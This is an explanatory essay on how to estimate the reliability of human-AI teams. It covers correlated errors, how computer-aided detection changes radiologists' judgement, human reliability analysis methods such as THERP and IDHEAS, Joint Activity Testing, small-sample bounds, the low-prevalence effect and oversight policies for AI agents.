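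Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

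People and AI systems differ more than two programs do, so they should be less likely to make the same errors. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested how well 136 people and four AI models could tell real photographs of the kind used in legal disputes from AI-generated ones. It describes people's errors as largely uncorrelated with the models' errors, which correlated strongly with one another. But the models spotted, on average, only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best generators, and people did no better than chance on them. If most of the fakes that reach a court come from generators like that one, combining the judgments of people and models would help much less than the overall figures suggest.

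When failures are rare, even a weak correlation between errors can also make joint failures much more common than the product rule predicts. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, a hospital compares clinicians with a language model on 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong on 8% of them, the model alone on 6%, and both on 1.5%. The total error rates are therefore 9.5% for the clinician and 7.5% for the model, and multiplying them predicts that both will be wrong on 0.71% of cases. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.1, but they fail together about twice as often as predicted.

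Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals run this kind of audit before adopting a model, and reject one that shares too many errors with their clinicians. One possible limit is 1.2 times the rate of shared errors that independence predicts. They calculate that, at the error rates in their example, a model and clinician whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most hospitals would struggle to find 20,000 cases with established diagnoses, so an audit will more often detect a large overlap than rule out a small one.

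Theoretical work often assumes that team members' errors are independent, which keeps the mathematics manageable. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) assumes that human and AI errors are independent given the true answer, and notes that its formula generally fails if the human and the AI share systematic weaknesses. Campagner and colleagues make a similar assumption, which fits a setting where neither member sees the other's output, but they accept that it may not hold in many real deployments.

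A team's failure rate can't be calculated from its members' separate failure rates when the members influence each other. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a clinician and a language model both listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that tested the two separately could find a small overlap and then lose much of the benefit by showing the model the clinician's answer.

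### A reader and a cancer-detection tool

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents a model that allows for this influence. In the model, a specialist called a reader examines breast X-rays with the help of a computer tool that marks suspicious areas, then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so the only possible failure is not recalling the patient.

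Their first attempt follows the way designers intended people to use the tool. The reader studies the X-ray alone, then looks at the marks and examines anything she overlooked. A cancer escapes detection only if both miss it:

**P(detection fails) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance**

Here the covariance measures whether the X-rays that are hard for the tool are also hard for the reader. Once the tool or the reader has detected the cancer, the reader still has to judge it correctly.

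Strigini and colleagues abandon this model because they doubt that it describes how people work. Readers may not separate noticing a feature from judging it, which makes the two kinds of error hard to measure. They may also judge a feature differently because the tool marked it.

Their second model makes no assumption about how the tool affects the reader. It uses the reader's failure rate when the tool succeeds and her failure rate when it fails:

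**P(reader fails) = P(tool succeeds) × P(reader fails, given that the tool succeeds) + P(tool fails) × P(reader fails, given that the tool fails)**

The same formula works for the 100 cases. Ana, who followed the AI more readily than Ben, ends up wrong on six of the 80 cases the AI gets right and 16 of the 20 it gets wrong. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.22, which matches the team's actual failure rate, but it needs data on Ana working with the AI instead of her error rate when she works alone.

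Because X-rays vary in difficulty, Strigini and colleagues apply the formula separately to each class of cases, then average the results, weighting each class by how common it is. Their example has two classes and uses invented figures, though they consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of cases in the trial** | 80% | 20% |
| **Share of cases in the field** | 90% | 10% |
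| **Tool fails** | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| **Reader fails when the tool succeeds** | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| **Reader fails when the tool fails** | 0.18 | 0.90 |

On easy cases, the probability that the reader fails is 0.93 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.18, or about 0.143. On difficult cases, it is 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.90, or 0.605. The overall failure rate is therefore 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. The reader and the tool each perform as well in the field as in the trial, so the rates differ only because of the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy and difficult cases.

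A hospital can make this correction for any trial if it knows how often the team fails on each class of cases and how common each class is among its own patients. But the classes have to capture what makes cases difficult. If the X-rays classed as difficult are harder at the hospital than in the trial, the corrected figure will still be wrong.

### Where a better tool helps

Suppose the designers can cut the tool's failure rate to a tenth of its current level, but only on one class of cases. Easy cases make up 90% of the cases in the field, so improving the tool on those seems the obvious choice.

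| Probability that the reader fails | Trial | Field |
|---|---|---|
| **Original tool** | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| **Tool improved on easy cases** | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| **Tool improved on difficult cases** | 0.198 | 0.171 |

Among 1,000 patients with cancer in the field, improving the tool on easy cases removes about 57 of its misses, but the reader then finds only about two more cancers. Improving it on difficult cases removes about 37 misses, and the reader then finds about 18 more cancers.

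To explain this, Strigini and colleagues define an index for each class of cases x:

**t(x) = P(reader fails, given that the tool fails) − P(reader fails, given that the tool succeeds)**

The index is 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04 for easy cases and 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 for difficult ones. On easy cases, the reader does almost as well when the tool fails, so there is little to gain by fixing it. Using the index, the formula becomes:

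**P(reader fails) = average over all cases of [P(reader fails, given that the tool succeeds) + P(tool fails) × t(x)]**

The first term also limits how much a better tool can help. It averages 0.166 in the field, so even with a tool that never failed, the reader would still miss about 166 of 1,000 cancers unless her own work changed.

The averages of the tool's failure rate and the index aren't enough to calculate the second term. In the field, the tool fails on 10.4% of cases on average, and the average index is 0.086. Multiplying these and adding 0.166 gives a team failure rate of 0.175, which is 0.014 too low. The difference is the covariance between the tool's failure rate and the index. It is positive because the tool fails most often on difficult cases, where its failures also raise the team's failure rate the most.

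Ana's index for the 100 cases is 0.80 − 0.075, or about 0.73. Ben fails on 12.5% of the cases the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, so his index is about 0.48. They both fail on 22% of cases now. If a new AI made half as many errors and neither changed how they reacted to it, Ana would fail on about 15% of cases and Ben on about 17%. If it made twice as many errors as the current one, Ana would fail on about 37% and Ben on about 32%. Ben's failure rate depends less on the AI's because he is less inclined to follow it.

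The index can be high even when the tool doesn't influence the reader. If half the X-rays in a class are so clear that the reader and the tool always succeed, and the other half so unclear that both always fail, the index is 1 even if the reader never looks at the tool. Strigini and colleagues therefore suggest that "coherence index" would be a safer name than "importance index". Before a hospital spends money on a tool because the index is high, it should check whether the class mixes easier and harder cases. That check could require a much larger trial.

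The calculations also leave out healthy patients. Designers can often reduce a tool's misses by making it mark more areas, but the tool will then mark more harmless areas. A complete assessment would need a second set of figures for how often the reader recalls healthy patients.

### When the reader changes too

All of these predictions assume that the reader's two failure rates stay the same when the tool or the case mix changes. In practice, a reader who finds that a new tool rarely fails may check its output less carefully. If she started missing two more of every 100 easy cancers, almost all of the gain from improving the tool on difficult cases would disappear. The model's predictions would then be wrong until someone measured her failure rates again with the new tool.

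Strigini and colleagues consider this risk but think it may be small in cancer screening. Fewer than 1% of the people screened have cancer and the tool misses few of those cancers, so readers may not see enough misses to notice that the rate has fallen. Because cancer is so rare, researchers keep trials reasonably short by including a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, which may make readers more alert than they are at work. The model can adjust for how many cancers are easy or difficult, but it can't predict how a reader's attention will change.

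There is good evidence that a tool can change how well readers do. *Computer Aided Detection* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues) describes two studies that used X-rays including many cancers the tool had missed. One group of readers saw the tool's marks, and an equivalent group saw the same X-rays without them. Readers recalled 73% of the cancers without the tool and 61% with it. For cancers on X-rays where the tool had made no marks, they recalled 54% without the tool and 33% with it.

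Separate tests of the readers and the tool wouldn't have revealed this effect. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, although the manufacturer had warned against using the tool this way. The two groups contained different readers, so part of the gap could be due to a difference in skill. The X-rays also included far more of the tool's misses than readers would normally see, so the overall drop from 73% to 61% is a poor estimate of the tool's average effect in a clinic.

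Newer work suggests that the problem isn't limited to cancer screening. Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) uses evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power to argue that even very accurate systems lead experts to verify less and notice fewer of the automation's failures. Researchers quoted in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommend testing the AI and its users together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. This would measure how often users fail when the AI fails. A trial of a very accurate AI might include too few AI failures to estimate this rate.

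Strigini and colleagues reply to the objection that changes in behaviour make their model useless. They argue that a trial for every new tool and every hospital may be infeasible, and that the model at least lets an analyst calculate how much a suspected change would matter. This defence is reasonable for small changes. After a large one, such as replacing a tool that marks X-rays with one that writes a diagnosis, there is little reason to think the old figures still apply.

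### Human reliability analysis

Engineers at nuclear plants face a similar problem when they estimate how often failures of several safeguards will lead to an accident. Some of those safeguards are people, so engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to make mistakes in critical tasks. They can then include human error in the same calculation as failures of pumps and valves.

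Most methods start with a standard error probability for a type of task and multiply it by factors for the conditions, as the National Academies' *Human Reliability Analysis* explains:

**Error probability = standard probability × performance shaping factor**

If the standard probability of an error is 0.001 and the analyst judges that time pressure makes the error five times as likely, the adjusted probability is 0.005.

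The analyst then has to decide how much one error affects the next. An operator who misreads a gauge may also misjudge how to respond. The best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), dates from the 1960s and has five levels of dependence, and its 1983 handbook gives a formula for each. In the table, k is the probability of the second error if it were independent of the first, and both errors have a basic probability of 1%.

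| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | With k = 0.01 | Probability of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | k | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Low** | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| **Moderate** | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| **High** | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 51% | 1 in 200 |
| **Complete** | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Choosing "low" dependence instead of "zero" makes the double error about six times as likely, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement and on the formulas. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the formulas have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

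Yang and Park show that all five formulas are versions of one:

**Probability of the second error after the first = a + (1 − a) × k**

The degree of dependence, a, is 0% for zero dependence, 5% for low, about 14% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. Estimates from records of students operating a simulated nuclear plant ranged from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. These estimates are very rough because, for each pair, both actions failed in only one or two of 12 to 16 trials.

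The dependence estimates are also probably too high. Yang and Park couldn't measure k, the students' basic error rate, so they used a standard value of 0.1%, and students may well make more errors than that. In one pair of actions, the second failed in 20% of the trials where the first had failed, which they count as 20% dependence. If k were 10%, the dependence would be only 11%.

The formula can also describe a person and an AI. In the 100 cases, the person working alone is wrong on 30% of all cases and on 50% of those the AI gets wrong, so *a* is about 29%. This falls between THERP's moderate and high levels. The moderate level gives eight cases where both are wrong and the high level gives 13, but the true number is ten. None of the levels can describe the most useful kind of pair, a person and an AI that tend to fail on different cases. That would require negative dependence, and Herberger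 and Boring note that THERP's levels run only from zero to complete.

### A successor to THERP

The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, developed a method called IDHEAS-ECA. The analyst breaks an action into critical tasks and asks how each could fail through problems with detection, understanding, decision-making, action or teamwork. The probability of each kind of failure depends on conditions such as the environment and the system the operator is using. The calculation uses human error data from many sources, including training on plant simulators.

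In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), the analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, instead of choosing one of five levels of dependence. The analyst checks for five connections between the two actions, which may involve the same systems, happen close together in time, involve the same people, take place in the same location or follow the same procedure. If none applies, the analyst treats the actions as independent. If the actions share a faulty procedure and nobody has a chance to recover from it, the second failure is certain.

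For cases in between, a quick version of the method gives each relevant effect of the first failure a probability, d, of causing the second:

**Probability of the second failure = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …**

If the basic probability is 1% and the analyst rates two effects at 5% and 10%, the result is about 15%. The formula treats the effects as independent, but the analyst at least has to explain where the dependence comes from. In November 2025, the NRC invited public comments on the guidance until January 2026 (*Research Information Letter Report*, 2025).

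The guidance counts only increases in the chance of failure. Kichline and colleagues explain that current practice doesn't lower the probability of a later error when an earlier action succeeds. This caution is sensible for a nuclear plant, but the method fits poorly when an AI advises a person, because good advice is supposed to make the person less likely to fail. An analyst who treated the AI's answer as the first action would count the harm from bad advice but not the benefit of good advice, unless the basic probability already included that benefit.

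### Does the analysis work for human–AI teams?

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that analysts can still use most modern methods. These methods start from what the person has to do, and in Bye's view it matters little whether the person's technology contains AI. A control room operator who has to notice a wrong diagnosis faces a similar task whether the diagnosis came from a language model or an older program.

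Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident. An analyst could treat the AI as part of the interface, as a source of complexity, as something operators need training for or, if it began to resemble a colleague, as part of teamwork. But the numbers in the existing methods were not set with AI in mind, and if the AI keeps learning, the analysis may soon be out of date. The three authors are particularly worried that analysts could easily overestimate how well people who hardly ever act would take over in an emergency.

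Both positions are partly right. The methods lead analysts to ask useful questions about any operator, such as how much time she has and whether she can see what went wrong. Bye's argument supports keeping those questions but gives no reason to think that an error probability estimated for an operator with conventional instruments applies to one who has accepted an AI's advice 500 times in a row. Bye leaves open whether analysts should study the person and the AI separately or as one system. The cancer screening results support studying them as one system, since the readers' failure rate depended on what the tool showed them.

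*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) makes the broader criticism that established methods still model a single operator with a single error probability, and that small changes can't add the missing interaction between team members. This is somewhat unfair to IDHEAS-ECA, which includes teamwork among the things that can fail. As an alternative, *TEAM-SimHRA* simulates teams with language models. Simulated operators could help analysts find problems they hadn't thought of, but their error rates would need checking against those of real crews before anyone used them in a safety calculation.

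The existing methods have a similar weakness. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that early methods, including THERP, suffered from inconsistent expert judgement and too little validation against simulator data. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) says that analysts still lack validated models and data. Adding an AI makes the shortage worse because analysts then need separate human error rates for when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong.

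The failure rates that matter for nuclear plants may be too low to measure. Bye contrasts an AI that is right 94% of the time with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. If a person's review were the only safeguard against this AI's mistakes, the person could miss no more than one in 60,000 of them. Confirming this in a simulator with 95% confidence would require the person to catch about 180,000 AI mistakes in a row.

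## What does an average score conceal?

Testing a person and an AI together means evaluators don't have to work out the pair's failure rate from separate ones. But they usually report the result as an average, and a respectable average can hide serious problems. For example, Ana's score of 78 on the 100 invented cases doesn't show how little protection she offers against the AI's mistakes. An average can also hide that a tool helps some people and harms others. And if a disaster happens once in several thousand cases, most trials will be too small to contain one.

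### One tool, 50 readers

The tool behind the 2003 reliability model, which marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, also went through a clinical trial. Fifty readers examined the X-rays of 180 patients twice, once with the tool's marks and once without, in random order. Sixty of the patients had cancer. The trial found no significant change in sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers recalled for further tests) or specificity (the share of healthy patients they didn't recall).

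A hospital might conclude that the tool makes no difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. They gave each cancer a difficulty score, which was the share of readers who missed it without the tool. They also scored each reader's skill without the tool:

**Discriminating ability = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy patients recalled**

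A reader who recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy patients scores 0.6, and one who recalls patients at random scores zero. The 50 readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the readings made with the tool and another to those made without it. Each model estimates the chance that a reader of a given ability will recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two models' results is the estimated effect of the tool.

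The tool raised the 44 less discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but it lowered the six most discriminating readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

Povyakalo and colleagues think that gains and losses cancelled out in the original average. The small gain applies to 1,980 readings (44 × 45) and amounts to about 32 more recalled cancers, while the large loss applies to only 90 readings and amounts to about 13 fewer. The net gain is therefore 19 in 3,000 readings, so complete cancellation would also require losses among the other readers and cancers. But a trial of this size probably couldn't detect a net gain of 0.6 percentage points. All 50 readers also recalled 18 of the 60 cancers unaided, so on nearly a third of the readings the tool could not improve recall but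 could reduce it.

The 14.5-point figure warrants some caution because the analysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the boundaries between the groups after seeing where the effect seemed to change, then measured the effect in the same data. This tends to exaggerate differences, and the confidence intervals don't account for it.

Luck may also explain part of the drop. The six best readers were classed as the best partly because they did well without the tool, and people picked for a good performance tend to do worse on another attempt. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that ability wasn't significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, which isn't very reassuring. Without the tool, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers recalled 29%. If that gap were pure luck, we would expect the six to fall to about 29% in their other readings,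 which would account for 11 points of the 14.5-point drop. Some of the gap is surely skill, so luck probably explains less than that. A better test would classify readers on one set of X-rays and measure the tool's effect on another.

### When the tool is wrong

The tool may have hindered good readers because it correctly marked only 27% of the difficult cancers, where their skill mattered most, compared with 82% of the easier ones.

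The two experiments described earlier included many cancers that the tool had missed, so they show how readers respond to such failures. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) gives results for all 30 cancers in the set, including six, probably invisible on X-rays, that the earlier figures left out. The tool had missed 20 of the 30, marking either only the wrong places or nothing. The 20 readers with the tool, all of whom had taken part in the clinical trial, had a sensitivity of 52%, compared with 68% for the 19 readers without it.

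| Type of patient | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer, correctly marked** | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| **Cancer, marked in the wrong place** | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| **Cancer, no marks** | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| **Healthy, with marks** | 92% | 87% | +5 |
| **Healthy, no marks** | 94% | 88% | +6 |

The biggest loss was on cancers with no marks, which fits the suggestion that readers took an unmarked X-ray as reassurance. But the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they added the group without the tool only after seeing how badly the first group had done. The readers with the tool also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, where it should have helped, and five points better on healthy patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that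 this group may have been less willing to recall anyone. If that reluctance lowered their score by nine points on every type of cancer, the missing marks would account for the other 16 points lost on the unmarked ones.

Not all the readers noticed that the tool was doing badly. Ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, when it had missed about twice that proportion. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

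### Joint Activity Testing

If people respond so differently to good and bad advice, an evaluator should measure both. Joint Activity Testing, which engineers at Ohio State University have been developing since 2020, does this deliberately. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating the people and the machine together as the challenge to them increases. It works roughly like this:

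1. The evaluators choose the arrangements to compare, such as nurses working alone and nurses who see an AI's predictions.
2. They collect cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and score how challenging each one is. The score might be the distance between the AI's prediction and the truth.
3. People work through the cases under each arrangement, and the evaluators score what the people and the AI achieve together.
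4. The evaluators plot performance against challenge, with a separate curve for each arrangement.
5. They look for places where performance collapses and use the shape of the curve to anticipate cases they didn't test.

An invented example shows what the curve adds. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on equal numbers of cases at three levels of challenge.

| | AI mostly right | AI somewhat wrong | AI badly wrong | Average |
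|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 95% | 90% | 55% | 80% |
| **System B** | 84% | 80% | 76% | 80% |

Systems A and B have identical averages, but a hospital that can't tolerate a collapse should prefer System B. If the AI is badly wrong on only one case in 100, System A will have the better average on the ward. The hospital then has to decide how much that higher average is worth.

Predicting performance on untested cases is the most doubtful part of the method. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which promotes the method to industry, lists such predictions among its advantages. But an evaluator who had tested System A only at the two easier levels would have seen a five-point fall and might have predicted 85% for the hardest level, where the real figure is 55%. The curve can show a collapse coming only if the tests include cases close to the difficulty at which it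 happens.

### What does "120% worse" mean?

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods used the method in a study that they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. It involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each of whom reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. They saw each patient's vital signs and lab results in one of four ways:

- with no AI help
- with the AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
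- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations

They then rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others as good performance.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

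These percentages measure changes in participants' concern, not shares of patients or mistakes. Each is the change in concern divided by the gap between participants' average concern for emergency patients and for other patients when they worked without AI. Suppose those averages are 7 and 4, a gap of three points. An improvement of 53% to 67% is then a shift of about 1.6 to 2 points in the right direction, and a loss of 96% to 120% is a shift of about 2.9 to 3.6 points in the wrong direction. A loss of 100% would lower concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 4, so participants would worry no more about her than they normally would about a non-emergency patient.

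An average score can hide predictions that make performance much worse. Suppose every prediction either improved performance by 60% or misled people and reduced it by 110%. If one prediction in ten were misleading, average performance would still improve by 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110 = 43%. The average would show an improvement until about 35% of the predictions were misleading.

Adding the annotations, which could have helped participants spot a bad prediction, made no significant difference. Rayo told Ohio State News that the prediction had overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. The screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, so a less striking design might do less damage, though the study doesn't settle this.

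The number of participants is impressive, since most of the laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30, but there were only ten patients, so the results for the most misleading predictions must depend on a few of them. If one of them had an unusual illness that made her hard to assess, it affected everyone who reviewed her case, and adding another thousand participants wouldn't have fixed that.

We also can't tell from a drop in concern whether a nurse would act differently. A nurse whose concern falls from 9 to 7 may still go straight to the patient's bed, while one whose concern falls from 5 to 4 may not go at all. On a real ward, a nurse could also look at the patient again or ask a colleague. The study is good evidence that misleading predictions distort judgement, but it can't show how many patients they would harm. That would also depend on how often the AI is badly wrong on the ward,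 which the study didn't measure because it varied the AI's performance deliberately.

### No failures so far

Suppose the hospital wants its pharmacists and their AI to let through fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous prescriptions. It tests them on 100 dangerous prescriptions and they catch every one. Even a team that lets through one in 100, ten times the target, would get the same result 37% of the time.

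To see how much a perfect result proves, let p be the chance of failure on each trial and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

**P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ**

The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives:

**n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3**

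When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

For a target of one in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials without a failure to reach 95% confidence (the exact number is 2,995). For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the hospital needs about 4,600. If the team fails once, the hospital needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

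All 3,000 trials have to be dangerous prescriptions, because the claim is about those. If ten in 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, the hospital would have to follow about 300,000 prescriptions to see 3,000 dangerous ones. It would also have to notice every failure. If half of the harmful prescriptions that got through were never discovered, a record with no known failures would only support a bound of 6 ÷ n.

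### When 3,000 trials are really far fewer

The rule assumes that each trial provides new information. But a hospital is much more likely to have 30 pharmacists check 100 dangerous prescriptions each than to find 3,000 pharmacists to check one each.

Suppose the AI has wrongly approved all of these prescriptions, and one pharmacist in 20 approves whatever the AI approves, while the rest catch every error. The true failure rate is 5%. But there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 pharmacists in the trial is careless. The hospital would then see 3,000 successes and no failures, and the rule would give an upper bound of 0.1%, which is 50 times too low.

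Statisticians often allow for this with an effective sample size:

**Effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]**

Here m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between results from the same person. If r is 0, every trial counts in full. If r is 1, the hospital has only 30 effective trials, because each pharmacist gets the same result every time. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 3,000 trials to about 504 effective ones, which raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.6%. The hospital can't estimate r from a trial with no failures, so it has to use a value from another source or assume a cautious one.

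The same problem arises when many people see the same cases. In the experiment with misleading marks, at least 18 of the 20 readers missed seven of the nine unmarked cancers. Those 140 readings mostly show that seven cancers were hard to find with that tool. In the clinical trial, all 50 readers recalled the same 18 cancers without the tool. If the trial had included only those cancers, all 900 readings would have been correct. The rule would then have put the miss rate below 0.33%, although the readers missed 24% of the cancers in the full set.

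A hospital that can run 3,000 trials should spread them over as many different people and cases as possible, and report how many of each it used.

### Rare things are easier to miss

Trials often include extra dangerous cases to save time, which can change how people behave. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, in the experiment that started research on this effect, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

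Wandering attention may explain why people in older vigilance studies missed more brief signals when the signals were rare. It is a weaker explanation for misses in medical images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, so the signal is still there after a lapse in attention.

A better explanation is that people start to demand more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (measured by c), by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things (measured by d′) didn't reliably change. The size of the shift is probably an overestimate, because small studies reported the largest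 effects and usable data were available for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of the cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

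The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have reduced misses in the clinic, because the radiologists thought the patients there were real. That seems right, though they may also have been busier there. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, possibly because its task was easy.

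These experiments concern cancers and other visual targets, but someone checking a very accurate AI is also looking for something rare. If the same effect applies, people will catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes as it improves and makes fewer of them. A trial that includes many AI mistakes would then overstate the share that people catch at work.

Adding more checkers may not help much if the rarity of the target affects them all in the same way. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of seven students missed slightly more, because voting only helps when most voters are right.

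It seems more promising to change how rare people think the danger is. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Workers also labelled practice cells and received feedback on them. Raising the share of cancerous practice cells from 20% to 50% made workers miss fewer cancers among the unlabelled cells but raise more false alarms. Airports do something similar when they project fake weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

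But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the benefit depends on which targets people practise finding. They had people search for two rare letters, T and O, and inserted extra trials with known targets. The more often a letter appeared in the extra trials, the better people became at finding it. A pharmacy that keeps inserting fake dosage errors may therefore get better at catching real ones without getting much better at catching patient mix-ups.

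Inserting known cases into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, is probably the most realistic way to measure how often people miss rare dangers, but it is slow. At 50 cancers every nine months, one hospital would need 45 years to collect the 3,000 cases required to support a claim of one miss in 1,000.

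## How can the reliability of human review of an AI agent's work be established?

An AI agent can produce far more work than anyone has time to check. Many organisations therefore accept part of its output unseen and send the rest to a person. They follow an oversight policy, which is a rule that says which outputs a person must review and what the person may then do. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a formula for how reliable this arrangement is:

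**Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted work + share reviewed × success rate of review**

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to audit patient records. It accepts 70% of the agent's answers without review, and 80% of those are right. If review produces the right answer in 90% of the remaining cases, overall reliability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83. If review produces the right answer in only 60% of them, overall reliability is 0.74. The agent and the policy are the same in both cases, so the hospital can't tell which figure applies until it knows how often its reviewers reach the right answer.

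Rearranging the formula gives the success rate that review must reach to meet a target:

**Break-even review rate = (target − share accepted × accuracy of accepted work) ÷ share reviewed**

For a target of 0.80, review has to succeed (0.80 − 0.56) ÷ 0.30 = 0.80 of the time. But a trial only estimates the accuracy of the accepted work. If the hospital tries 100 cases and 56 of the 70 accepted answers are right, the true accuracy could be as low as about 70%, at the 95% confidence level. In that case, even perfect reviewers couldn't bring reliability up to 0.80. With the same proportions in 1,000 cases, the lower limit is about 77%, and at that limit review has to succeed about 86% of the time.

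### Choosing a policy, then testing it

Chatrath and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Their framework, which they published in September 2026, is called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The evaluators run the agent on a representative set of cases with known answers. For each case they record whether the agent was right and how confident it said it was.
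2. They use half of the cases to choose a policy. Each candidate policy accepts answers above some level of confidence and sends the rest to a person. The evaluators pick the cheapest one that meets the reliability target, which is the one with the fewest reviews if every review costs the same.
3. They freeze the policy.
4. They apply it to the other half of the cases and calculate a lower confidence bound for reliability. The policy qualifies only if this bound reaches the target.

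The unseen cases are necessary because the policy that does best on the first half probably does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues also aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing a policy. Across all the agents and targets they tried, 95% of policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% without it.

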